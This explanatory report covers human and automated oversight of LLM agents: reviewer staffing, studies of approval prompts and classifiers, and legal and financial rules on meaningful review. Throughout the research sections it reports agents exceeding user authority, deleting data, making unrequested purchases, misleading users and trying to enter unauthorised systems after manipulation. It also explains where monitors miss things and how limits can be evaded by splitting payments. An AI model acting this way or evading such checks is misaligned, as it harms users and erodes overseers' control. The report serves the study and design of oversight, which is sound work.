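The difficulty of the supervisor's work also changes as the machines improve. In its letter to Markey, Motional said unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90 percent of its remote interactions in 2022 but about 6 percent by 2026. Remote staff at the Chinese company Pony.ai told Wong that cars now get around parked vehicles and street-cleaning trucks that used to prompt a request. The staff now spend more of their time on unusual situations and worried passengers. During a hailstorm in September 2025, one of them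 spent several hours checking that cars had stopped safely and calling the people inside.

An upgrade that cuts an agent's requests from 12 an hour to three may not let one reviewer handle four times as many agents. If the upgrade removed the easy requests and the remaining ones take four minutes each, the workload per agent hasn't changed.

### Reviewing fewer decisions

Few companies will want a reviewer for every four agents, so most will look for decisions that nobody needs to check. The simplest method is to review a random sample. This saves labour in proportion to the share of decisions left unchecked, and reviewers can work at a steady pace because no decision is waiting for their approval.

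Sampling can find common faults by reviewing relatively few decisions, but it is a poor defence against rare disasters. If a fault affects 2 percent of decisions and reviewers recognise 60 percent of the faulty ones they see, a random sample of about 250 has a 95 percent chance of exposing it. A fault that affects one decision in 10,000 would require a sample of about 50,000 for the same chance of detection.

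Sorting decisions by risk lets a company use reviewers' time more selectively. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) suggests leaving low-risk, reversible actions to automated rules. People would review actions that are irreversible, unfamiliar or high-impact, and those where the system's confidence is low. If a tenth of the 1,200 requests needed review and each took five minutes, the company would need 13 reviewers instead of 25, and they would spend five times as long on each request they reviewed. As with the German lenders' traffic lights, though, a case that the software wrongly classifies as clear may get no human review.

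Systems also differ in how much human review they need to be reliable. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target of 76 percent, one needed a person to review 39.2 percent of its cases and the other 29.6 percent. If 1,200 cases arrive an hour, each review takes a minute and reviewers are busy 80 percent of the time, the first system needs ten reviewers and the second eight, a difference that a buyer would miss by comparing only accuracy.

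Ranking a queue by risk speeds up high-risk cases by making low-risk ones wait longer. Suppose the reviewer who can handle 20 cases an hour receives 19, of which 15 are high-risk. If the reviewer always puts high-risk cases first, even interrupting a low-risk one, high-risk cases take 12 minutes on average from arrival to decision and low-risk cases take four hours. The average for all cases is still one hour. This is sensible if the ranking is right, but a dangerous case with a low score may wait for hours.

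Rankings go wrong in predictable ways. Olsen and Goodrich imagine a security guard whose screen shows whichever camera has detected the most movement. In a windstorm, the guard sees mostly waving trees. Showing each camera in turn avoids this, but an intruder may come and go while the guard is watching another. Letting the guard choose can produce better selections, but choosing takes more effort as the number of cameras grows.

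Reviewers also need a rule for which actions software should escalate to them, and escalating more is not always safer. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who made no mistakes for a set number of reviews. After that, the chance of catching a dangerous action fell by two percentage points with each further review, to a minimum of 20 percent. The software could escalate any share of 125 actions by a coding agent, many of them chosen because they were hard to judge. When the reviewer made no mistakes for the first 25 reviews, the best policy escalated 64 percent of the actions and let 42 percent of the dangerous ones through, while escalating everything let 57 percent through.

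The simulation was bound to show an effect like this because it assumed that reviewers tire in this way. Turan acknowledges this and calls for a study with real people. Still, the mechanism is plausible, and it means that each unnecessary escalation tires the reviewer as well as taking up a minute. People may also disagree about which escalations are unnecessary. When Turan had a language model label the same actions in the role of different reviewers, it labeled 87 of them safe as the "pragmatic" reviewer and only 45 as the "cautious" one. A company that adopted the cautious standard would send its staff about twice as many actions to review.

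When junior reviewers escalate requests to senior ones, they create a second queue, which needs its own staffing calculation. If the 25 reviewers escalate 5 percent of the 1,200 requests, and a senior colleague needs ten minutes for each, the company needs another 13 people. *Flow-by-Flow* makes the same point about any route for cases that exceed a limit. If the route has too little capacity, a backlog forms there.

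If reviewers still have more work than they can do properly, the remaining option is to slow the agents down. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* proposes a maximum load per reviewer for each level of risk. Above that load, the system must delay requests or pause low-priority agents until the company adds reviewers or the load falls. If five of the 25 reviewers in the example called in sick, the company would have to pause 20 of its 100 agents to keep the other reviewers' workload the same. With all 100 agents running, the 20 reviewers would have exactly one minute for each request and no time to catch up.

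## How well do people review the actions of LLM agents?

The company with 100 agents could hire enough people to spend a full minute on every request and still not know how many dangerous requests those reviewers would refuse. The best evidence on this comes from coding agents, which write and run software on a programmer's computer. A programmer may answer dozens or hundreds of their requests a day, and researchers can check afterwards whether a command was harmful or a piece of code was wrong.

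### What the reviewer sees

A permission prompt names an agent's next action and waits for the user to allow or refuse it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that Claude Code, the company's coding agent, originally had to ask for permission before it ran a command or modified a file. Such prompts make the user a gate in Baum and Laux's sense, at least until they click "don't ask again".

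An approval prompt shows the agent's next step, but the reason to refuse it may lie several steps earlier. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni et al., 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the outside auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, then asks to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is unremarkable, so a user who sees only this request has no reason to refuse it.

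The missing history is usually in the agent's trace, a record of its plan and actions that often includes summaries and screenshots. Traces are long, and people miss things in them. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), 12 employees of a large technology firm supervised a browser agent called Magentic-UI. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of 12 attempts ended in a wrong answer, although the participants could read the trace and correct the agent. In a different case, a participant read in the log that the agent had added three items to a food order and believed it, but the agent had added only two.

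### Approving prompts and rejecting plans

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 percent of permission prompts but rejected 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval. Most of the commands were presumably harmless, so the 97 percent doesn't show how many users were approving prompts without reviewing them. The 39 percent isn't a detection rate either, because a user may reject a safe plan to have the work done differently. But users evidently read plans closely enough to disagree with them. A plan describes what the agent intends to do before the work starts, when changes are easy to make, whereas a permission prompt interrupts the work for approval of a single command.

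Many users set up their agents to skip some or all permission prompts. By June 2026, nearly half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without asking, and many of these rules were broad enough to permit almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. In the formula for harm prevented, these choices reduce the share of harmful decisions that users review, and their detection rate applies only to that share.

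Programmers report similar habits. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permissions, about 48 percent said they read requests carefully, 34 percent said they skimmed them and 21 percent said they approved by default, with some giving more than one answer. A third said they had become less careful over time. However, 77 percent said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. That is a sensible way to ration attention if users can quickly tell which requests are risky.

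### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic also tested whether people notice a dangerous request. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work with Claude Code in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one prompt as a seeded error, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage, because only the displayed text had changed.

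The testers refused it in 143 sessions, or 13.6 percent. Anthropic's automatic reviewer, a classifier built on a language model, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, and the remaining figures follow by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
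| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the person and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. People seem to have been a weak backup for the classifier, since they refused only 5 percent of the commands it missed, compared with 15 percent of those it blocked. If people's mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of its 116 misses.

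Letting people overrule the classifier would have been much worse. If they had decided as they did in the study, 800 of the 937 blocked commands would have gone ahead. Users would probably review a command more carefully if they knew a classifier had flagged it, but the study did not test this.

People also refused fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Turan's simulated reviewer, which started out perfect and never fell below 20 percent, looks optimistic in comparison. But Anthropic does not say that it chose the moment of the planted command at random, so the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked through fastest from the start.

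With 1,053 testers, the true detection rate for such a group is probably between 12 and 16 percent. The study's design raises more serious doubts than chance does. Anthropic sells Claude Code, and the result supports a feature that makes the product more convenient. The testers were not working on their own projects, and some may have reasonably assumed that no command in a test environment could do harm. Programmers whose own files are at risk might read more carefully.

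Each tester also saw only one planted command, so the study can't show whether one person in seven catches nearly every dangerous command or everyone catches about one in seven. In the first case, an employer could find the attentive people and give them the job, but in the second it would have to change the job.

Anthropic does not report the false alarm rate for either the testers or the classifier in these sessions, which is the most important omission. In Anthropic's earlier test on 10,000 ordinary actions from employees' work, the classifier blocked only 0.4 percent of the harmless ones. It also missed 17 percent of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the employee authorised. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9 to 30 percent.

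Anthropic collected those 52 actions from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so attentive people do catch some of them. The company called the classifier a poor substitute for careful human review when the stakes are high. By August 2026 it was comparing the classifier with typical users rather than careful reviewers, and it made automatic review the default for most individual and team subscribers. The agent goes back to asking the user after the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session.

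### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic's second comparison uses sessions of real work from May and June 2026 that its safety software had flagged for review. A language model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had requested the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those with automatic review.

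These percentages depend on how often the software flags each kind of session, which Anthropic does not report. If it flagged 1,000 of every 100,000 manual sessions and 3,000 of every 100,000 automatic ones, the reported rates would imply serious unrequested harm in 63 manual sessions and 72 automatic ones. Automatic review would then look safer among flagged sessions but allow more harm overall. If the software flagged manual sessions more often, the advantage of automatic review would be larger than it appears.

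Users also chose their own mode, and their choice may reflect the risk of the work. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, quotes an engineer at the software firm Gusto who uses automatic review for most tasks but checks each action by hand when working on live infrastructure. If other engineers do the same, manual sessions will more often involve systems where serious harm is possible. Randomly assigning modes would remove this problem, but the company did not do this in real sessions.

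### When only the user knows what is allowed

An independent test of automatic reviewers gave much worse results. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code on 128 maintenance tasks such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files. The requests were often vague. For example, a user might ask the agent to delete outdated files from certain experiments without telling it to leave colleagues' files alone.

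The three automatic reviewers approved between 54 and 93 percent of the actions that exceeded the user's authority. Claude Code's reviewer approved the fewest, 13 of 24, but it also blocked 19 of 52 authorised actions. No reviewer was significantly more likely to block an unauthorised action than an authorised one. Replacing the reviewer's model with a stronger one did not usefully improve the results. Claude Code's reviewer then approved far fewer unauthorised actions, but only because the stronger model refused to give a verdict, which the product treats as a block.

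Most of the failures occurred because the rules were unstated. Of the 143 forbidden actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared in neither the request nor anything the agent had read. When Yang and colleagues added a sentence stating what the agent was allowed to touch, the reviewers' miss rates on the same actions fell from 67–92 percent to 8–26 percent. The reviewers also blocked fewer authorised actions. The agents improved even more, proposing no forbidden actions in 384 repeat runs with the added sentence.

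This helps explain why Anthropic's classifier stopped 89 percent of the planted commands but did badly here. A clearly dangerous command can be detected without knowing who asked for it, but deleting a file may be fine or disastrous depending on whose file it is. Anthropic found the same weakness. In most of the misses it examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented.

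A person may have an advantage in such cases because the user knows which files are theirs, just as the Citigroup trader knew what the risk report should show. Yang and colleagues did not test people, so they can't show how often users would have applied that knowledge. A user can also state the restriction in the request, and then no reviewer has to watch for the forbidden action.

### Programmers and members of the public as reviewers

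Coding skill helps people check an agent's finished work, although they still miss a lot. In *Looks Fine to Me*, 36 programmers each used an agent to complete six short tasks. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks missed. The instructions warned that passing the checks did not prove the code was correct. Participants found and fixed the hidden defect in 28 percent of tasks in the first round and 51 percent in the second, after seeing how their earlier solutions had turned out. Practice may explain part of the improvement.

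Beginners fixed 17 percent of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced programmers 57 percent. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, but the pattern suggests that knowing the underlying work helps a reviewer more than being used to the tool. However, *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) found that only 8.6 percent of 303 participants noticed when a compromised agent was misleading them, and that experts did worse than others in some scenarios.

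When the programmers missed the defect, they usually didn't realize it. They rated their confidence at four or five out of five in 79 percent of those tasks. Time spent was a better indicator of success. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, though part of the extra time presumably went on the repair. Successful reviewers also spent a larger share of their time not typing, perhaps because they were reading. An employer who judged reviewers by their on-screen activity could therefore reward the wrong people.

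Seeing checks fail may have briefly made participants more attentive. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the defective task came straight after one with failed checks, but 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond the assigned task, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass and reading the user's recent bank transactions. One group approved or refused every action and blocked 60 percent of the seven. This may understate their vigilance, because one of the seven was a phone call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many people would welcome and almost everyone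 allowed. Excluding that call, the group blocked 68 percent.

For a second group, a language model approved eight routine actions and sent the other ten, including all seven unrequested ones, to the participant. This group spent about 12 seconds on each prompt, compared with eight in the first group, but blocked only 54 percent of the unrequested actions. Removing the easy prompts saved time without making people more selective. Eighteen prompts may be too few to tire anyone, so reducing the number of prompts could still help in longer sessions, such as those in Anthropic's study.

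A third group set standing rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and accessing private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. An "ask" rule postpones the decision, so it cannot protect a user from later inattention. When prompted, the group approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions, and overall they blocked 40 percent. Yan recruited some of this group later, without random assignment, so part of the difference between groups may come from the participants.

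### Better summaries

If the evidence against an action is buried in the trace, a clearer display should help. Hossain and colleagues tested this with 80 unpaid volunteers, who each judged 12 requests from an agent, half of them unsafe. Four groups of 20 saw different displays:

| What reviewers saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests refused | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55% | 8% | 16 seconds |
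| Exact details of the action | 43% | 10% | 23 seconds |
| The same details, the user's original instructions and a full log | 33% | 13% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 24% | 14% | 33 seconds |

In the invoice example, the last display showed that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows and was about to send it to the auditor, but not whether this broke the user's instructions.

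Part of the improvement came from a greater readiness to object, since refusals of legitimate requests also rose. Between the short description and the last display, the detection rate rose from 45 to 76 percent, and d′, which measures how well reviewers tell safe and unsafe requests apart, rose from about 1.3 to 1.8. A rough estimate from signal detection theory is that reviewers with the short description would have caught about 57 percent if they had only become as ready to object as those with the last display. The rest of the gain came from greater accuracy in telling the requests apart.

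Most of the gain came from giving people more information, and the benefit of organising it is less certain. After adjustment, the last display reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the full log, but the plausible range ran from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. Reviewing with the last display also took twice as long as with the short description, so a company that adopted it would need about twice as many reviewers for the same number of requests.

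Summaries also have to be correct. The volunteers saw accurate ones, but in a separate test the detection software found 89 percent of 120 violations. A reviewer who relies on such a summary may never learn about the rest. The summary was also no better than the log when a violation depended on a chain of steps. Reviewers approved seven of 30 such requests with either one.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues got a more worrying result when they redesigned Magentic-UI's trace. Their new display listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the supporting evidence. Another 12 technology workers used both displays to judge whether the agent's answers were correct. When they recognised a wrong answer, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new display and 271 with the original.

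Overall accuracy rose only from 73 to 77 percent. The published averages imply that participants recognised 13 of 24 wrong answers with either display, so the improvement came entirely from recognising more of the correct answers. Their average confidence when they missed an error rose from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale. The display put a green tick beside each requirement that the agent had assessed as met, including those it had not met, which may have reassured people. The sample was tiny, but the result suggests that how quickly or confidently people use a review screen is a poor measure of how well it works.

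The detection rates in these experiments are probably higher than a firm could expect in practice. Volunteers caught 45 to 76 percent of unsafe requests when half of the requests were unsafe, and Yan's first group caught 60 percent when seven of 18 actions were unrequested. Anthropic's testers each saw one planted command, and 14 percent caught it. This gap is consistent with research on how people miss more targets when targets are rare, but the tasks and participants differed too much to attribute all of it to rarity.

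### Reviewing plans

The 39 percent rejection rate suggests that reviewing plans may be a good use of human judgement. *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways for 48 people to supervise an agent on live websites. Agents took fewer problematic actions under the plan-based strategies, but these strategies did not improve people's ability to correct the problematic actions they could see by nearly as much.

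In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), 248 people used agents that planned and then carried out simulated everyday tasks, including credit card payments and flight bookings. The agents worked well when the plan was good and the user stayed involved where necessary while the agent carried it out. But users easily put undeserved trust in plans that seemed plausible.

Experienced users seem to combine several forms of oversight. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes a study of Anthropic's usage data, in which experienced users approved fewer individual steps but interrupted the agent more often. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), based on interviews with 17 developers, found that they set limits beforehand, planned with the agent, watched it work and reviewed the results. Most of their tasks were small, so watching was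 optional and later review was fairly easy, but an agent that runs overnight leaves its user much more to check.

These studies tested programmers, technology workers and members of the public. None used licensed financial supervisors, even those that involved payments. A licensed supervisor might recognise a breach of the rules that an ordinary user would miss. But users review work they requested themselves, whereas a supervisor at a financial firm would often review agents acting on other people's instructions. Unless the firm records those instructions precisely and shows them beside each request, the supervisor will lack the same information as Yang and colleagues' automatic reviewers.

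## What does the law now require of human reviewers?

A person's approval can change a decision's legal status without changing its outcome. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a lender that uses software alone to refuse loan applicants faces restrictions that do not apply if an employee genuinely takes part in the decision. Because this gives lenders a reason to include an employee, courts and regulators have reason to examine what that employee does.

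### When a human signature counts

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. Firms may still automate such decisions if this is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. Where they rely on a contract or consent, they must let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision. A firm normally has one month to act on such a request, and up to two more if it is complex.

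A lender cannot avoid these rules simply by having an employee click "approve" after the software has decided. Under guidelines that Europe's data protection authorities adopted in 2018, a decision still counts as solely automated if employees routinely apply the software's result without any actual influence on it. The oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. The guidelines did not apply to Fidelity's options reviewers, who worked in the United States and would have struggled to consider all the relevant data in 12 seconds.

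The EU Court of Justice extended Article 22 to credit agencies in its SCHUFA ruling (case C-634/21) of 7 December 2023. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from Schufa, the German credit agency. The applicant asked Schufa how it had reached the score. Schufa explained its method in general terms but withheld the weights as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision.

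The Court of Justice held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. The Court of Justice was also concerned about a gap in protection, because if only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, the applicant could demand an explanation only from the lender, which usually does not know how the agency calculated the score.

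Article 22 can therefore still apply when a loan officer is involved at the end of the process. The court set no percentage at which a lender draws "strongly" on a score, so whether the article applies depends on how lenders use the score in practice.

The ruling makes it legally relevant how often people follow the software, but that rate is a poor measure of whether they catch its errors. Suppose a lender's staff refuse 98 of every 100 applicants with low scores. If they approved ten more at random, it would be harder to argue that the lender draws strongly on the score, but applicants would be no better protected against errors. The court had to decide who was really making the decision, and a lender can answer that without knowing whether its reviewers improve the decisions.

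In February 2025 the court ruled on a case in which a mobile phone operator had refused someone a contract after an automated credit check. It held that people are entitled to an explanation, in a form they can understand, of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A score alone gives an applicant little to contest, but an explanation might reveal that the software counted an old debt as unpaid, and the applicant could then give a human reviewer evidence that it was paid.

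Article 22 protects individuals, so it does not cover most algorithmic trading, or an LLM agent's transfers of a company's cash between accounts. It could cover an agent that collects an applicant's documents, obtains a credit score and drafts a recommendation for a loan officer. The officer might think they were weighing several pieces of evidence when the draft depended almost entirely on the score.

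### Newer rules in Britain and Europe

Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 put the word "meaningful" into law. Since 5 February 2026, a decision has counted as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether human involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling, the automated analysis of a person's characteristics or behaviour.

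The Act also made automation easier. Firms may now make most significant decisions about people without human involvement, provided they tell those people about the decision, let them respond, and offer human intervention and a way to contest the result. Stricter conditions still apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health information. A British lender can automate a decision openly and offer a review to those who ask, so it has less reason than a European one to employ a reviewer merely for show. But, as at the Michigan unemployment agency, a review on request helps only people who learn of the decision and respond.

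Parliament did not define meaningful involvement in detail. It let ministers specify by regulation which cases do or do not qualify, so they could add a more exact test without a new Act.

The EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive goes further than the GDPR by giving borrowers a right to human intervention whenever the assessment of their creditworthiness "involves" automated processing of personal data, even if an employee made the final decision. The borrower can demand a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing, express their own view, and ask the lender to review the assessment and the decision. If a lender refuses an application, it must tell the borrower about the automated processing and how to contest the result. National laws under the directive had to apply from 20 November 2026. They cover most consumer loans of up to €100,000,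 but not mortgages.

This avoids much of the argument over whether a reviewer's involvement was meaningful. But the directive does not require the second reviewer to be independent of the first or to have information the first lacked. The German adviser's customer with the severance payment would benefit if the reviewer could take that payment into account. If the reviewer had to enter the same figures into the same form, the software would presumably refuse the customer again.

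### Reasons instead of reviewers in the United States

American credit law requires lenders to explain refusals. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender generally has 30 days from receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses, it must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to obtain them. The lender cannot just say that the applicant fell short of the required score or its internal standards. The rule's official commentary suggests that more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant.

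No person has to review the application. The rule applies equally to refusals by loan officers and models, so a lender cannot avoid it by having an employee sign off on the model's decisions.

A stated reason can help an applicant catch a mistake that a human reviewer would miss, because the applicant knows the correct facts and has an incentive to check. If the notice gives "insufficient income" as the reason, an applicant who earns $90,000 may realise that the lender recorded $9,000. Reasons are less useful when the model read the data correctly but gave it the wrong weight, and the law gives the applicant no general right to have a person reconsider the case.

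### What the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act sets more detailed duties. It classifies systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk, except those used to detect fraud. Article 14 applies to the company that develops the system (the provider), and Article 26 applies to the organization that uses it (the deployer), such as a bank. A bank that builds its own system may be both.

Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The people assigned to oversee it must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The provider must also supply the system to the deployer in a form that enables overseers to "remain aware" of their possible tendency to rely on it too much, which the Act calls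 automation bias.

Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep its automatically generated logs for at least six months. Banks can meet some of these duties through the records and controls that financial law already requires.

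The duty to design for oversight may matter more than the duty to make overseers aware of automation bias. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers caught far more unsafe requests with a fuller display, whereas teaching Skitka's students about automation bias did not help them notice events the aid failed to announce. A paragraph on the bias in a provider's manual gives overseers some awareness of the problem, but there is little reason to expect it to help them notice what the software leaves out.

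The Act does not define the competence a credit reviewer needs or require a licence. Nor does it set a time for each review, a limit on cases per reviewer or a detection rate. It does generally require at least two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it, but only for certain systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. Legislators were evidently willing to prescribe staffing where a mistake could lead to the wrong person's arrest. Whether two reviewers would catch many more credit errors is uncertain. Students in Skitka's simulator did no better with a second crew member, but they worked side by side, whereas the Act requires separate checks.

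The duties for credit scoring were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but amendments adopted that year postponed them to 2 December 2027. A system in service before then generally comes under these rules only once its design changes significantly, so a bank could keep using an old scoring model without meeting the Act's oversight standard.

Many automated advisors are outside these duties because the Act's list of high-risk uses doesn't include trading algorithms, robo-advisers or models that assess loans to companies. An LLM agent is covered if its purpose is on the list, regardless of how autonomous it is. An agent that scores consumers for a €500 loan would therefore need human oversight under Article 14. An agent that trades €5 million of shares would instead be subject to financial rules, which include real-time monitoring and a kill switch.

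### American guidance on agents

FINRA applies its existing supervision rules to agents, and its 2026 guidance lists some ways agents make supervision difficult. An agent may exceed the authority its user gave or meant to give it, and its many steps may be hard to trace afterwards. A general-purpose agent may also lack the knowledge a specialised financial task requires.

The guidance lets firms decide where to involve a person. For generative AI more broadly, FINRA suggests storing prompts and outputs, recording which model version was used, and having people regularly check the output for errors or bias. These records would help an investigator reconstruct what the software did, but they would not show what the reviewer read before approving it unless the firm logged that too.

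FINRA based its January 2026 observations on conversations with numerous firms. In *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, Ruppert describes six types of agent that firms are exploring, including ones that write software, detect fraud, watch for market abuse and execute trades. He notes that agents lack the tacit knowledge of human employees. An experienced clerk might know without being told to phone a client who asks to sell everything on the day of a funeral, but an agent may need an explicit instruction.

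The agents that watch for market abuse add another layer of supervision. If one closes an alert about a suspicious trade, a human supervisor has to judge whether the agent was right, usually without seeing the trades it never flagged. Ruppert reports "varying levels of human oversight" for these agents and for those that execute trades, but gives no figures on how many people oversee them or how often those people intervene. He states that his article creates no new requirements.

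Federal guidance on model risk tells American banks how to validate and control the models they use. The original version, from 2011, called for "effective challenge" of models by people with enough incentive, competence and influence to secure changes, which also describes a good supervisor of an agent rather well. But when the federal banking agencies revised the guidance in 2026, they excluded generative and agentic AI because these technologies were new and changing quickly. Banks must still manage the risks of their agents under general standards of sound management, but the guidance gives them no specific instructions for these systems, for which established methods are least adequate.

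### The Financial Stability Board's twelve practices

The most detailed financial guidance on overseeing agents is *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), from the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of financial authorities internationally. The FSB published a consultation draft on 10 June and the final version on 15 October. The twelve practices are voluntary.

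The draft's practice on human oversight defines meaningful oversight by its effects as well as its form. People must have "sufficient ability, authority, and incentive to intervene", and their work should improve decisions, prevent harm or provide redress. Incentive is an important addition to the AI Act's requirements of competence, training and authority. Fidelity's reviewers were licensed and could refuse an application, but their quota rewarded speed. The FSB suggests judging reviewers partly on the quality of their decisions, tracking when they override the AI, and using patterns in those overrides to improve the system and its oversight.

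The FSB's draft also says that involving a human does not by itself ensure effective oversight. An agent may take hundreds of intermediate steps and make an error in any of them, and the FSB considers it impractical for people to monitor agents' decisions in real time as their use grows. It therefore describes several forms of oversight. A person might approve every decision where accuracy matters more than speed, as with a health insurance claim. For a highly autonomous agent, people might instead decide what it may do and use other software to monitor for problems. The firm and its staff remain accountable even if machines do most of the monitoring.

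One of the draft's case studies shows how a large international bank puts this into practice. The bank monitors more than 80 million signals a day for fraud. Its agent looks for new patterns and proposes rules for detecting them, and the bank's fraud analysts must approve each rule before it takes effect. The analysts can thus review a rule that may affect thousands of payments instead of reviewing the payments one by one. The agent has helped to create or update three quarters of the bank's card fraud rules, and fraud losses fell by more than 20 percent in the first half of the 2026 financial year compared with the same period a year earlier. The analysts' contribution to these results is unclear, because the FSB does not report how many proposed rules they rejected or whether those rules would have done harm.

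Another bank uses generative AI to extract financial data and draft credit proposals for small businesses, which cut the time for a preliminary proposal from more than a day to 15 minutes. The system extracted data with more than 80 percent accuracy, and the employees who approve credit rated more than 70 percent of its text as valuable. In tests, it matched manual review at finding inconsistencies and possible signs of fraud. But if a proposal contains 20 extracted figures and 15 percent are wrong, the approver has three errors to find. The FSB does not report what share of extraction errors the approvers caught, so readers cannot judge from its account whether the review was meaningful.

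For agents that handle money, the draft suggests requiring human approval or dual authorisation above a value each firm chooses, and restricting direct access to payment systems. A limit on single payments would be easy to get around, even by accident. An agent that needs approval for payments above $10,000 could move $495,000 without it by sending 50 payments of $9,900. In 2018, Citigroup's staff bypassed an exchange's limit in much the same way, by splitting an order in two. A limit on the daily total would prevent this.

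The FSB's draft recommends analysing patterns in reviewers' decisions to check that oversight is effective. A firm might investigate reviewers who consistently approve an agent's recommendations without changes, which the FSB calls rubber-stamping, or whose overrides suggest that the agent is pursuing the wrong goals. This is a reasonable way to choose whom to investigate, though a good reviewer of a reliable agent would also approve nearly everything. The draft also recommends that people try to trick agents into exceeding their limits, but does not suggest planting errors to test the reviewers.

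The October version put more emphasis on supervising agents. According to The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026), a Reuters report, the FSB now calls for more intensive human oversight of higher-risk uses, and for clear, risk-based triggers that determine when an agent must seek approval. A trigger fixed in advance depends on the firm's ability to predict which actions will be dangerous, rather than on the agent judging its own uncertainty or a supervisor noticing something odd.

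The FSB also dropped the draft's suggestion that firms adapt their personnel controls to treat agents as "synthetic employees". It now warns that agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. A manager who has watched a new employee handle 50 routine payments correctly can reasonably expect sensible behaviour in a slightly unusual case, but has less reason to expect it from an agent with the same record. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) describes a life insurer whose tests showed that people could manipulate agents into trying to enter unauthorised systems. One agent tried to delete data files.

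### When a bank certifies the agent

Some banks have started to certify their agents, which the FSB describes in its draft as part of how banks keep track of the AI they use. Some large international banks maintain a central inventory, which may list each system's purpose, risk rating, responsible staff and approvals. For agents, some also record the tools each agent can use and the restrictions on it.

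An agent that several departments use complicates such an inventory. Suppose one agent reads invoices for the accounts department, checks suppliers for the compliance team and summarises contracts for the lawyers. If the bank records only the three uses, it may find a fault in one and fail to warn the other two departments. Some banks therefore track permitted uses and known risks for the agent itself. Staff in the more mature organisations review the agent, approve it within defined boundaries, and record its certified status and permitted scope.

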